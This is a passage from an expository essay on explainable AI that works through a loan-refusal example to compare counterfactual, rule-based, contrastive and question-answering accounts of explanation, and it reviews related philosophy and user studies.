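Suppose Ana mentions her letter to a colleague who earns 40, owes 20 and has also been in the job for a year. The colleague applies, scores 80 − 60 = 20, and is refused. What the lender told Ana was true, because she would have got the loan with an income of 40 and everything else unchanged. But it suggested a rule to her that doesn't hold for her colleague.

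At least three generalisations fit both Ana's refusal and her imagined approval:

- The lender approves anyone with an income of 40 or more.
- Among people who owe 10 and have less than two years in their job, the lender approves those with an income of 40 or more.
- Among people with less than two years in their job, the lender approves those whose income is at least 25 plus one and a half times their debt.

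The first rule is false, as the colleague found out. The second is true of everyone it covers, but it covers very few people and might soon stop covering Ana. Suppose she borrows another 4 to pay for a course and then finds a job that pays 40. She now scores 80 − 42 = 38, and the lender refuses her again. She would have known from the third rule that she needed 46. She needs this rule if her debt might change, and it holds until she has been in a job for two years, when the 25 drops to 20.

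### Windows and shovels

Buijsman argues that a counterfactual explains only when it suggests a reasonable generalisation. When someone throws a baseball through a window, "If the ball had been slower, the window wouldn't have broken" seems to explain something, and we fill in the rule that glass breaks when something hits it fast enough. "If the Earth had been much more massive, the window wouldn't have broken" is also true, because stronger gravity would have pulled the ball to the ground before it reached the window. But the sentence baffles anyone who doesn't work that out, and Buijsman thinks this is because it suggests no rule to them.

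Near counterfactuals can be baffling too, so it isn't enough to reply that a heavier Earth is a remote possibility and that both definitions give priority to near ones. Wachter and colleagues discuss adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an image that people barely notice but that make a classifier give a completely different answer. Finding one is mathematically the same task as finding a nearest counterfactual. Wachter and colleagues want to exclude the altered images because they aren't possible photographs of anything, and the plausible set P in the later definition excludes them.

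Buijsman's next example satisfies P. A classifier labels a photograph of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel, from a collection of difficult photographs by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, as "banana". When the shovel is red or blue, the classifier labels the dragonfly correctly. The red-shovel picture is plausible and almost identical to the original, yet "if the shovel had been red, the model would have said dragonfly" still sounds odd as an explanation.

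The counterfactual is still somewhat informative. Most people would guess from it that the model associates yellow with bananas, and Buijsman's preferred explanation is that the image is mostly yellow. But a single case can't settle which rule about yellow the model follows. The model might respond to any yellow object, to long yellow objects, or to the amount of yellow in the picture. An engineer would have to try more pictures to find out. So the example is good evidence that one counterfactual leaves the rule open, but weaker evidence that it explains nothing.

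A defender of bare counterfactuals can also appeal to David Lewis, whom Karimi and colleagues quote. Lewis held that to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history. If a model's inputs are causes of its outputs, then "with an income of 40 you would have got the loan" provides some of that information. By this standard, even the sentence about the Earth's mass explains the broken window a little. Buijsman needs a reason to require more of an explanation, and the colleague's refusal illustrates the best one available. People act on the rules they infer, so an explanation should not leave them to guess the rule.

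### Rules that leave out the alternative

Giving a rule isn't automatically better than saying what would have changed the output. In 2017 Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi defined an explanation as a rule that predicts a black box's response to certain inputs. For a robin classifier, the rule could be that it answers "yes" to exactly the images in a certain set, the pictures of robins. Buijsman objects that this describes what the classifier does without giving any reason for it. If a child asks why a bird is a robin, we say that it has a red breast rather than list other robins, and that answer also tells the child what would make a bird something other than a robin.

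The same fault affects the rule that nobody with an income of 30 or less and a debt of 10 or more gets automatic approval. The rule is true and covers Ana, but she can't tell from it whether an income of 31 would be enough or whether her debt matters.

Some tools give both a rule and counterfactuals. LORE, which Guidotti and colleagues built, might give the rule that a bank denies loans to clerks under 26 with an income of 800 and no car, and the counterfactual that it would grant the loan if the income were above 900. Neither the rule nor the counterfactual covers an income of 850. Buijsman concludes that LORE comes close to explaining the output but doesn't explain it, because no single rule covers both the denial and the approval.

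Feature attributions also tend to fall short of the definition. A heatmap over a photograph shows which pixels mattered but not how the output would change with them, so on Buijsman's view it isn't an explanation. Ana's attribution (+60 for income, −30 for debt) has the same gap. Someone who knew that the model was linear could divide 60 by her income of 30 to recover the weight of 2, but the attribution alone doesn't show what another thousand of income would do. Buijsman accepts that such methods are useful. One heatmap showed that a classifier was recognising tench, a kind of fish, by the fingers of the anglers holding them, and its developers could see that something was wrong without a full explanation. Unlike a heatmap, a decision tree built to imitate a model normally does count as an explanation, because its branches lead to different outputs.

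### What people learn from rules and examples

Buijsman cites experiments to support all this, including work by Brian Lim and colleagues in which rules helped people predict a system's behaviour. The closest test is *Evaluating XAI* (2021), by van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues. They asked healthy people in the Netherlands to imagine having type 1 diabetes and to use an invented system that advised a higher or lower dose of insulin. One group saw rules with the advice, one saw examples, and one saw no explanation.

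In the first experiment, 45 people worked through 18 situations with the system's advice. They then faced 30 new situations, and for each one they had to predict the advice and pick the factor that decided it. The people who had seen rules were clearly better at picking the factor, but neither kind of explanation significantly affected how well people predicted the advice. Compared with no explanation, the rules also made people feel they understood the system better, but this feeling did not correlate significantly with performance on either task.

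In a second experiment with another 45 people, the system gave wrong advice a third of the time. People who saw either kind of explanation followed the advice more often than people who saw none, but they did not make correct decisions significantly more often.

Buijsman reads this as a comparison between rules and bare counterfactual cases in which the rules did better, but the rules themselves contained counterfactuals. A typical rule stated that the temperature was below 10 degrees and the system advised a lower dose, and that above 30 degrees it would have advised a normal dose. LORE's output has much the same form, including the gap between the two thresholds. The examples were two past situations, one on each side of the boundary, with the advice that had proved correct in each. So the experiment compared stating the boundary with giving people two cases from which to work it out. The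 result suggests that stating the boundary helps people see which factor matters, but the experiment didn't test whether a generalisation works better than a well-chosen counterfactual. With 15 people in each group, it could also easily have missed a modest improvement in prediction.

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) examined how people generalise from explanations of single decisions. Participants played private lenders and saw 16 loan requests at a time, each with a predicted risk of default. The predictions came from a random forest, a model that combines the votes of decision trees, here 100 of them. Colours showed each feature's Shapley value, its share of the difference between that prediction and the average one. Participants could also invent an applicant and see what the model predicted. Forty people took part with a moderator present and 107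 online.

Online participants rated their understanding at an average of 4.33 out of 7 before seeing any explanations and 4.75 afterwards. After they took an eight-question test on the model's predictions and saw their results, the average rating fell to 3.64. They answered an average of 2.66 questions correctly, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. The moderated group did slightly better, with an average of 2.85. Some people had built rules from fragments. One decided that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk and missed that another feature, such as gender, also had an effect.

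The colleague had the same problem, but Chromik and colleagues tested attributions, not counterfactuals. Every group saw explanations before taking the test, so the scores don't show how much the explanations helped. If anything, the result is awkward for both sides, because participants could produce as many counterfactuals as they liked and still did badly.

Both studies measured understanding, so using them to define explanation requires a further assumption. Sokol and Flach could easily accept one, since they hold that nothing explains unless it produces understanding. Erasmus and colleagues would answer that a true account remains an explanation even when its readers fail a quiz. Buijsman's definition doesn't mention readers, so it can't be refuted by low scores or proved by high scores for rules. The experiments do support the practical claim that people who see only individual decisions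 often come away with the wrong rule and too much confidence in it.

### Deeper explanations

Woodward's minimum is easy to meet, so Buijsman needs a way to rank the explanations that meet it. Buijsman uses Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock's idea that a deeper explanation answers more questions about what would have happened if things had been different, and breaks depth down into abstractness, scope and accuracy. David Watson and Luciano Floridi had already built a formal framework on Woodward's account, for one model at a time.

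Abstractness depends on which variables the rule uses. Suppose a pigeon has learned to peck at anything red, and it pecks at a scarlet card. "Because the card was red" is a better explanation than "because it was scarlet", since it also correctly predicts that the pigeon will peck at crimson cards. "Red" is more abstract because being scarlet implies being red, but not the reverse. Likewise, "the image is mostly yellow" is better than a list of yellow pixels.

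But variables can be too abstract. Suppose the pigeon also pecks when it gets food, a tickle on the chin or an electrical signal to the brain. "Because it met something stimulating" then covers every case of pecking, but it is a worse explanation. Buijsman therefore puts specificity first, which means leaving out whatever is irrelevant to the case at hand. He prefers the more abstract variable only when explanations are equally specific.

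Scope is the range of cases a rule covers, and Buijsman lets it extend to other models. The tench classifier relied on fingers because fingers appeared with tench in its training data, and using them was the easiest way to classify the images correctly. The same account explains why a hiring system for engineers might reject women. Accuracy is how often the rule is right. "High cholesterol causes heart disease" is less accurate than a version that specifies the harmful kind of cholesterol.

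These can conflict. Suppose several other lenders roughly follow the rule that people are approved if their income is at least four times their debt. The rule gives the right results for Ana, Ben and the colleague. It uses one abstract variable, the ratio, and has a wider scope than the formula. But it is less accurate about Ana's lender, which would approve someone with an income of 100 and a debt of 40. Buijsman suggests that a small decision tree might explain more than a larger and somewhat more accurate one, but gives no way to work out how much accuracy a gain in scope is worth. It's also unclear which other models should count, because Buijsman says they should be relevant to the one in question but leaves relevance for later work.

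A table could list every possible applicant with the score the lender would give. Buijsman thinks such a table would be a poor explanation because its variables are too concrete and it applies to only one model. But the lender's formula uses the same variables, applies to the same model and gives the same answer to every what-if question. The formula is obviously the better explanation, even though it ties with the table on all three measures. Its advantage is brevity, or something close to it. Buijsman mentions ease of grasping as a possible further virtue but sets it aside as hard to define without more experiments.

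### One number may be all Ana needs

This would not trouble Wachter and colleagues much, because they wanted explanations to help people act more than to convey how a model works. Their three aims are to help people understand a decision, contest it, and find out what to change to get a better one. They doubt that an account of a network's logic could be meaningful to a layperson at all, since a network can have ten million parameters and people can hold about seven items in working memory. A counterfactual is short, and the lender can give it without publishing its formula.

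The defence is strongest when someone wants to contest a decision. Suppose Ana earns 40 but a clerk typed 30. She can see at once from the counterfactual, without needing a general rule, that she was refused the loan because of the mistake. Holding everything else the same is right here, because correcting one figure on a form doesn't change the others.

In real life, changing one figure may change others. Suppose an applicant called Cara earns 25, owes 10 and has been in her job for three years. She scores 50 − 30 + 10 = 30. With an income of 35 and nothing else changed, she would score 50 and get the loan. But if she gets the 35 by moving to a new employer, she loses the 10 points for long employment, scores 40, and goes to a human reviewer.

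Karimi and colleagues therefore separate contrastive explanations, which describe a profile that would have succeeded, from consequential recommendations, which describe actions that would produce one. A recommendation requires a causal model of the applicant's world, in which changing jobs affects both income and length of employment, and it must be something the person can do. When the United States refuses a visa to a PhD student from the Middle East, it may be true that a similar student from elsewhere would have got one, but the student can't change where they were born. Karimi and colleagues reviewed more than fifty papers and found that the vast majority produced only explanations, largely because recommendations need causal knowledge that is hard to get. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) still treats the two as separate problems. Even a good recommendation may fail if the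 lender changes its model before the person has finished following it.

Buijsman's generalisation doesn't solve Cara's problem either. She could know the whole formula and still forget that a new job resets her years of employment. Someone in Ana's position, who can get a raise from her present employer and doesn't expect her debt to change, needs no more information than "an income of 40" to act.

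Wachter and colleagues concede that a single counterfactual might involve a factor the person can't change when another would have involved one they can, and they recommend giving several. This helps, and it also comes closer to what Buijsman wants. If the lender tells Ana that either an income of 40 or a debt of 3.3 would have been enough, she may guess that the point halfway between them, an income of 35 and a debt of 6.6, would also have been enough. She would be right, because this lender's formula is linear. If the lender used a random forest, an applicant halfway between two approvals could still be refused.

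## What contrast does a why-question carry?

"An income of 40" is a good answer if Ana wanted to know why she didn't get the loan. But she might have wanted to know why her application never reached a human reviewer, and one more year in her job would have been enough for it to reach one. She could ask either question by saying "Why did you refuse me?" Some philosophers hold that an explanation is an answer to a why-question. On their view, nobody can judge an explanation of the refusal without knowing which question Ana asked.

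### From Bromberger to van Fraassen

The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite wrote in 1953 that an explanation is an answer to a "Why?" question that gives some intellectual satisfaction, but he did not develop the idea. According to Salmon's history of the subject, *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, Sylvain Bromberger made a sustained effort in 1966 to work out what such questions are and how they relate to scientific explanation.

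Bromberger's answers rely on what he called abnormic laws, which are general rules with their exceptions built in. For example, why does "Grünbaum" have an umlaut? English words don't have umlauts unless they come from a language that spells them with one, and this word comes from German. A similar answer for Ana would be that the lender approves every application except those that score below 50, and hers scored 30.

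Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, thinks Bromberger needed these special rules only because he overlooked an unspoken "rather than" in the question. Someone asking about the umlaut wants to know why the word has one rather than none. If the question already contains this alternative, the answer doesn't need to introduce it with a rule about what normally happens. Van Fraassen treats every explanation as an answer to a why-question, whereas Bromberger thought some explanations answer other questions, such as how something could possibly have happened. Peter Achinstein's later theory covers these explanations too.

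### What fixes the question

The same words can express different why-questions, and according to van Fraassen three things determine which one a person is asking:

- the topic, P, which is the statement the person wants explained
- the contrast class, X, which is a set of alternatives that includes the topic
- the relevance relation, R, which determines what sort of reason the person wants

The other members of X are the foils. Two people who ask "Why does the blood circulate through the body?" share a topic but can differ in R. One may want a mechanism, "because the heart pumps it", and the other a function, "to bring oxygen to the tissues". Ana might likewise want to know which of her figures counted against her, whether a clerk made a mistake, or why the lender cares about debt at all.

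A direct answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". It is true if P is true, every other member of X is false, and A is true. Here "because" means only that A is the sort of reason the person asked for. This is weaker than what most people mean by "because", which is that A made a difference. Van Fraassen considers whether A made a difference later, when evaluating how good the answer is.

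A why-question presupposes that its topic is true, that its foils are false, and that at least one reason of the right sort is true. "Why did the lender refuse Ben?" has a false topic because the lender did not refuse Ben, so the proper response is to correct the question. "Why did the lender refuse Ana rather than Ben?" would have a true foil if the lender had refused them both. If someone asks which typing error led to Ana's refusal and no clerk made one, the question has no true answer of the sort requested.

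People can't always tell whether these presuppositions hold. Van Fraassen says that a question arises in a context if the accepted background knowledge implies that the topic is true and the foils are false, and leaves open that there is a relevant reason. So someone can sensibly ask about typing errors before anybody has checked for them.

### Three foils for one refusal

Suppose Ana wants to know which of her figures counted against her. The topic stays the same throughout: the lender refused her application.

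If the foil is review, she was 10 points short. A second year in her job would have added those 10 points and brought her to 40, so "because you have been in your job for only one year" is a good answer. "Because your income is 30 and not 35" is also a good answer.

If the foil is approval, she was 20 points short. An income of 40 would have been enough, but longer employment alone would not. Two years in her job and an income of 35 would also have brought her to 50, so employment is still part of some answers.

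Ana might also ask why the lender refused her when it approved Ben. The foil is then that the lender refused Ben, which it didn't. Her income and short employment can't explain the difference, because Ben has the same income and has also been in his job for one year. Their debts differ by 7 thousand, which at three points per thousand accounts for the whole 21-point gap between their scores of 30 and 51.

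A true answer can do harm if nobody states the foil. Suppose the lender's letter to Ana mentions only her short employment, which explains why she didn't get a review. Ana takes it to explain why she didn't get the loan, so she waits a year, applies again with the same income and debt, and gets only a review. McDonnell thinks stating the foil would also help with the applicant who had a short contract but would have been rejected anyway because of ethnicity. The contract alone can't answer "Why rejected rather than accepted?", so asking the question that way may reveal the discrimination.

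In *The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions*, Temple (1988) argues that contrasts add less than this suggests, because the contrastive and plain readings of a why-question should be equivalent. The obvious plain version of "Why P rather than Q?" is "Why P and not Q?", but Ana's case is a problem for that translation. "Refused and not reviewed" is true in the same circumstances as "refused and not approved", because the lender never reviews or approves an application it refuses. Yet one more year in her job answers why she was refused rather than reviewed, but not why she was refused rather than approved. A defender of the plain reading could reply that two statements can differ even if they are true in all the same circumstances. That defence isn't far-fetched, since van Fraassen is inclined to accept the same claim for other reasons.

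### Better and worse answers

Van Fraassen also proposes ways to rank answers, though with "rather less confidence" than the rest of the theory. He suggests judging an answer by how probable it is given what we already accept, how strongly it favours the topic over its foils, and how it compares with the other available answers.

To judge how strongly an answer favours the topic, we have to set aside our knowledge that the topic is true, since otherwise nothing could make it more probable. Van Fraassen admits he can't say much about which background knowledge to keep. An answer favours the topic most strongly if, together with what we keep, it implies the topic and rules out the foils. Ana's three figures do this for anyone who knows the lender's formula.

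Other answers only shift the probabilities. Suppose the lender refuses 45% of all applicants, approves 45% and reviews 10%. Among those who owe more than 8, it refuses 40%, approves 5% and reviews 55%. Learning that Ana owes more than 8 makes her refusal slightly less probable. But it raises the odds of refusal against approval from even to 8 to 1, so her debt is a good answer to "Why refused rather than approved?" The odds of refusal against review fall from 4.5 to 1 to less than even, so the same answer is a bad one to "Why refused rather than reviewed?" Hempel's inductive-statistical theory can't capture this difference, since its test is only whether the refusal was highly probable.

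An answer can also lose its value when a better one comes along. In an example that van Fraassen takes from Nancy Cartwright, a university admits a smaller share of women than of men, and it turns down an applicant called Janet. "Because she is a woman" seems to explain this. But each department admits men and women at about the same rate, and women apply more often to departments that reject most people. Janet applied in history, and once we know that, her sex makes no further difference to her chances. Her choice of department "screens off" her sex, which means that

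Pr(rejected | history and woman) = Pr(rejected | history)

Ana's income, debt and employment screen off her address in the same way.

### Can anything explain anything?

Van Fraassen believed this theory solved the problem of the flagpole and its shadow, and told a story to show how. A guest at a French country house complains about a tower whose shadow spoils the terrace. The owner says he built it in 1930 and made it 175 feet high because Marie Antoinette would have been 175 that year. A housemaid tells the guest instead that the owner killed a maid he loved, and vowed that at every sunset the tower's shadow would cover the terrace where he had first declared his love. If her account is true, van Fraassen thinks, the length of the shadow explains the height of the tower.

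In the loan formula, a debt can likewise be explained by the score it helps determine. Suppose an applicant who earns 40 and has a year in her job borrows exactly 10 elsewhere, because any more would take her score below 50. If a friend asks why she owes 10, she can answer by citing her score. One can object that her plan explains the debt, just as the owner's vow explains the tower, and that both came before what they explain. On this view, explanation still runs from cause to effect.

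Kitcher and Salmon (1987), in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, object more generally that the theory puts no limits on the relevance relation. Their example is the question of why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on any other day of that year. If the relevance relation is astral influence, a true description of the positions of the stars and planets counts as an answer, and astrological theory might even predict the date. Since any relation could replace astral influence, they conclude that for any two truths there is a context in which one is the only explanation of the other.

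Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, follow Alan Richardson in calling this a misreading. Van Fraassen had written that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant". Context only determines which of the factors that are relevant according to accepted science count as explanatory. We should therefore reject the question about Kennedy's stars rather than try to answer it.

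Kitcher and Salmon had argued that any objective limit on relevance would seriously damage van Fraassen's position, because he denies that theories have any objective virtue beyond fitting the phenomena, and they think such a limit would be one. Lloyd and Anderson reply that we can tell which relations are objective only by consulting the theories we accept. People who believe in a deeper kind of objectivity would, in practice, accept and reject the same questions as people who don't.

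This handles the astrology case, but it works less well for explanations of a model. In van Fraassen's full statement, the candidates are factors that are objectively relevant or that the accepted theory lists as relevant, and a false theory can list the wrong ones. Suppose everyone at the lender's branch wrongly believes that the model uses addresses. "Because of her street" then cites a true fact of a kind that everyone there accepts as relevant, and the fact favours refusal over approval, but the formula has no term for addresses. The list of relevant factors should therefore come from the model, not from people's beliefs about it. For the loan formula, those factors are income, debt and employment. Nobody has such a list for a large network, and compiling one is much of the work of explaining its outputs.

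### Everyday explanations

Contrast became a common theme in XAI largely through Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller concludes that when people ask why something happened, they are asking why it happened instead of something else. They also rarely expect a complete cause. They select one or two causes from a possibly endless number, and biases affect which ones they select. Explanations are also social, in that people give them in conversation and fit them to what they think the other person believes. Miller adds that citing a cause usually works better than citing a probability.

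*Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) drew on this survey to argue that XAI should develop interactive methods that help people discuss and contest decisions. The survey's findings come mostly from research on how people explain things to each other, but Miller expects them to apply to AI explanations too because people attribute human-like traits to artificial agents. The survey concentrates on explanations of particular facts, so it is more relevant to Ana's question than to an auditor's question about how the model behaves in general.

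A foil helps select which reasons belong in an explanation, as when the comparison with Ben eliminated income and employment. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, measured this effect in programs that choose their actions using explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. One program fetches coffee from a staff kitchen. Winikoff's method gives six reasons why it picked up its own staff card, including that Ann was not in her office and that the program ranks kitchen coffee above shop coffee. The method gives only two reasons why it picked up its own card instead of a colleague's: the program had a card, and it ranks using its own card above using someone else's. Winikoff also generated 1,000 random plans and found that, beyond about ten reasons in the full explanation, the typical contrastive explanation stayed roughly the same length as the full one grew.

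### How people guess an unstated foil

According to a well-known story, someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and he answered that banks are where the money is. He explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner surely wanted to know why he robbed anything at all. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked ‘Why’*, investigated how listeners usually identify the contrast a questioner intends.

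In one study, 200 people in the United States each saw 15 short vignettes, three variations on each of five scenarios. In one scenario, Sally opens a window and someone asks why. The questioner might be asking why Sally opened it and not Frank, why she opened it instead of leaving it shut, or why she didn't turn on the air conditioning. The vignettes varied in details such as who wanted cooler air and whether it was hotter inside or outside.

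About a quarter of the participants saw the why-question and chose the foil they thought the questioner meant. The rest were in three groups that never saw the question. One group judged what could happen next, without knowing what Sally did. The other two groups knew what she did. One of them judged which alternative was closest to it, and the other judged what could have happened instead. Across the 45 options, choices of foil correlated at .58 with expectations beforehand, .62 with closeness and .82 with judgements of what could have happened instead. Besch and Gerstenberg conclude that people infer a foil by thinking about what would seem surprising once the outcome is known.

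The result is plausible, but the strongest predictor had an advantage because its question, "What could have happened instead?", is very close to "Instead of what?", which people had to answer when choosing a foil. The three predictors were also highly correlated, and participants chose from a list, whereas a real listener would have to think of the alternatives.

Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same tasks to four language models, 50 times for each vignette. Llama-3.1-70B's most common choice of foil matched people's most common choice in 12 of the 15 vignettes, and GPT-5.2's matched in 10. Two much smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, matched in 6 and 5, and random guessing would match in about 5. For every model except Qwen2.5-7B, the choice of foil correlated with the model's own judgements of what could have happened instead. But in a stricter analysis, none of the three judgements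 predicted any model's choices better than assuming that all options were equally likely. All four models are older than today's best, and they had to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning, so the scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do.

### Explanations aimed at a likely mistake

Another approach is to predict what the person would have chosen and use that as the foil. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 628 people, who picked the best of seven exercises for each of several fictional characters. One character, Natalie, is 62, is not very active and wants both stronger muscles and more flexibility. Most people would choose resistance training for her, but the AI recommends pilates. An ordinary explanation lists everything in favour of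 pilates. The contrastive one says that many people would choose resistance training, which may build muscle better, but that pilates does more for flexibility.

Buçinca and colleagues predicted the foil with a model trained on choices that other laypeople had made without help. One group saw explanations with this predicted foil, and another saw explanations with a foil picked at random. A third group chose an exercise first, and their choice became the foil. A fourth group got ordinary explanations, and a fifth got no AI. Everyone did five tasks alone, then 14 under their group's condition, then five more alone.

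On the last five tasks, after adjustment for how well people had done at the start, the average scores were:

| Help during the middle 14 tasks | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|
| Predicted foil | 47% |
| Participant's own choice as foil | 43% |
| Random foil | 41% |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% |
| No AI | 32% |

People who saw predicted foils learned significantly more than those who saw ordinary explanations. Their advantage over the random-foil group was not quite significant (p = 0.09), perhaps because any exercise on the list was a fairly sensible choice. More surprisingly, using people's real choices as foils did no better than predicting them. But the real-choice group saw fewer contrasts, because participants whose choice agreed with the AI's saw an ordinary explanation. This group also felt less competent and less free in their choices than those who saw a predicted foil before deciding.

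Predicted foils did not make people better at spotting bad advice. Buçinca and colleagues made the AI wrong in about 29% of cases, and people followed its wrong recommendations 58% of the time, whether they saw explanations with predicted foils or ordinary ones. In those cases the foil was also a wrong answer, so the explanation compared two poor choices and gave reasons for one of them. The experiment also measured what people learned about exercise, not about how the AI had reached its recommendation, and it tested them only immediately afterwards.

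### Answering without knowing the question

Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that people who ask chatbots why-questions may need to state the foil. This helps when the person knows the alternatives, but Ana might not know that the lender sends some applications to a reviewer, and then she couldn't ask why hers wasn't sent to one.

When a question doesn't state its foil, a system can also cover every possible one. Winikoff's method finds all the alternatives that were open to the program and combines the answers. For Ana's refusal, combining the three contrasts would bring in her income, her debt and her employment, which are all the model's inputs. The explanation would cover whichever foil she had in mind, but it would be no shorter than a full explanation.

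Guessing a single foil keeps the answer short, but it can leave out what the person wanted to know. Winikoff asked 104 people to compare full and contrastive explanations in six scenarios. They preferred the contrastive ones in two scenarios and the full ones in two, and had no clear preference in the other two. In one scenario where they preferred the full explanation, a robot had flipped a pancake with a spatula. The contrastive explanation compared this with tossing the pancake, so it didn't mention that the pancake was ready to be flipped. Winikoff suspects that tossing was not the alternative people had in mind.

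The damage from a wrong guess depends on what people do with the answer. In the exercise experiment, people learned something true about exercise even when the foil was random. But Ana could lose a year if the lender wrongly guesses that she was asking about a review. It's probably safest to guess the most likely foil and name it, so that the person can see if it's wrong. The lender could tell Ana that two years in her job would have got her a review and that an income of 40 would have got her the loan. It couldn't answer her question about Ben as easily, because it would have to tell her what he owes.

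## Which questions besides "why" can an explanation answer?

Ana may also want to know what a score of 30 means, how the model works, or what would happen if she paid off half her debt. Van Fraassen counted only answers to why-questions as explanations, but people also talk about explaining what a word means or how to lodge an appeal. Peter Achinstein's theory covers all of these. Several XAI schemes sort explanations by the question they answer, though "why" and "how" don't always mean the same thing from one scheme to another.

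### Explaining as something people do

In *The Nature of Explanation* (1986, first published in 1983), Achinstein starts with the act of explaining and treats an explanation as its product. Explaining is an illocutionary act, the philosophical term for something a person does in saying something, such as promising or warning. The speaker's intention matters to such acts. "I'll be there at six" is a promise if the speaker means to make a commitment, and otherwise may be only a guess.

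According to Achinstein, a speaker who explains something intends to make it understandable by getting the listener to know that what was said is a correct answer to some question. Suppose a clerk phones Ana and says "Your income is 30". This is an explanation if Ana has just asked what kept her score down and the clerk wants her to understand, but not if the clerk is only checking her form.

An explanation can answer any kind of question, and it doesn't have to cite a cause. It can be very short, as long as the listener can fill in the rest. Achinstein allows for rules, called instructions, that limit which answers are acceptable in a given setting, such as a law that makes lenders name the main factors in a refusal. The listener doesn't have to understand the explanation, because the definition requires only that the speaker intend them to.

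Achinstein's notion of explanation depends on the speaker's intention, which is awkward for software, since a program that prints "refused because of high debt" doesn't obviously intend anything. Sovrano and Vitali (2021), in *Generating User-Centred Explanations via Illocutionary Question Answering*, find the notion too abstract to program. They replace the intention with answering questions the listener hasn't asked, which a computer can do. In their example, someone who replies "I am fine" to "How are you doing?" has answered without explaining. The reply sounds more like an explanation if the speaker adds that they had been worried about having COVID-19 and turned out not to have it. A lecturer likewise answers questions the students don't yet know enough to ask.

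The two definitions can disagree. According to Achinstein, a lecturer who means to explain is explaining even if he guesses the students' questions badly. For Sovrano and Vitali, a search tool that happens to return all the right passages explains, even if nobody intended it to. One advantage of their definition is that a program can count the questions a text answers.

### Counting the answers in a text

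Sovrano and Vitali (2021), in *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI*, do this with a score they call the degree of explainability, or DoX. Calculating it takes five steps:

1. Someone lists the aspects that need explaining. For a letter to Ana, these might be "score" and "debt".
2. The program combines each aspect with a fixed set of general questions, called archetypes. Eight of these are single words (what, who, how, where, when, which, whose and why), and others are phrases such as "what is the result" and "instead of what".
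3. The program splits the text into clauses.
4. A language model turns every question and every clause into a list of numbers. The program takes the similarity between two lists as the clause's relevance to the question, and drops near-duplicates and clauses with a relevance below about 0.15.
5. For each question, the program adds up the relevance of the remaining clauses about each aspect, then averages over the aspects.

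If A is the set of aspects and P(q, a) is the total relevance of the clauses about aspect a to question q, the score for q is

DoX(q) = (sum of P(q, a) over all a in A) / |A|

and the average of this over all the questions gives a single number for the text. For example, Sovrano and Vitali list six aspects of heart disease. A sentence about getting an article into a journal scores 0 on them, and a sentence about how a lack of oxygen in the heart causes angina scores 0.29.

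Suppose Ana's letter has two clauses about her score, with relevances of 0.6 and 0.4 to "why", and one clause about her debt, with a relevance of 0.5. The letter's score for "why" is (1.0 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75. The lender then attaches a leaflet about debt in general, which contains ten different clauses with a relevance of 0.4 each. The letter's score rises to (1.0 + 4.5) / 2 = 2.75, although nothing in the leaflet is about Ana's refusal.

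Sovrano and Vitali tested the measure on two systems. One was a neural network for credit approval, with a method that lists the factors an applicant would need to change. The other predicted heart disease and came with feature attributions. In the first experiment, they scored each system's text with and without the output of its explanation method. When they used a language model called MiniLM for scoring, adding the explanations raised the average score from 0.46 to 1.52 for credit and from 0.53 to 1.49 for heart disease. A second language model gave lower scores but the same pattern. The increase is unsurprising, because the listed aspects were the ones the explanation methods deal with, and without those methods the text covered less than half of them.

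The second experiment compared the original explanations with tools that could also draw on web pages, 58 about credit and 103 about heart disease. The average score rose from 1.19 to 18.75 for credit and from 0.21 to 21.59 for heart disease. Sovrano and Vitali checked this against quiz results from two user studies, with 103 people for the credit system and 89 for the heart disease system. People with the extra pages did significantly better. But the comparison used only the questions that the original explanation couldn't answer, which were five out of seven for credit and 15 out of 18 for heart disease. So the result shows that people do better on a quiz when they have material that contains the answers. Many of the questions also weren't about the model, such as one that asked for the most common type of heart disease in the United States.

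The scores for individual questions are also odd. In the first experiment, the credit explanation scored 1.53 for "why", 1.51 for "when" and 1.46 for "where". An explanation of which factors led to a loan refusal has little to do with times and places, so the scores probably depend more on whether a clause shares the question's topic than on whether it answers the question. Since Sovrano and Vitali assume that the text is true, a letter that wrongly gave Ana's address as the reason could score as well as a correct one. They recommend using other measures to check correctness.

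DoX therefore seems to measure how much relevant material a text contains. Sovrano and Vitali might largely accept this description, because by "explainability" they mean the potential of information to be used in explaining, and they don't think the score can fully replace user studies. The score could help a regulator check whether a bank's documents cover every feature the law requires them to mention. But it can't show that a text explains a particular refusal, and a higher score doesn't mean a better explanation.

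The experiment in their other paper is more relevant to whether people need answers to questions besides "how" and "why". More than 60 people used one of three tools to learn about the same two systems. The first was a long static document, the second answered only "how" and "why", and the third also answered "what" and other general questions and let people type their own into a search box. Sovrano and Vitali report that answering more questions can significantly improve people's quiz scores. But the third tool added both the general questions and the search box, so it's hard to know how much each contributed to its advantage over the second.

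### Levels and roles

Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, sorts questions using three levels at which David Marr thought cognitive scientists should explain a system that processes information:

- The computational level covers what the system does and why that is appropriate in its environment.
- The algorithmic level covers how it does this, through which intermediate steps.
- The implementational level covers where in the hardware those steps take place.

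Zednik then matches the questions to people's roles in using a loan system. A bank teller who enters applications asks what the system does, and needs to know, for example, the format for dates of birth. The employee who decides on the loan, the applicant and the regulator ask why. Developers ask how and where.

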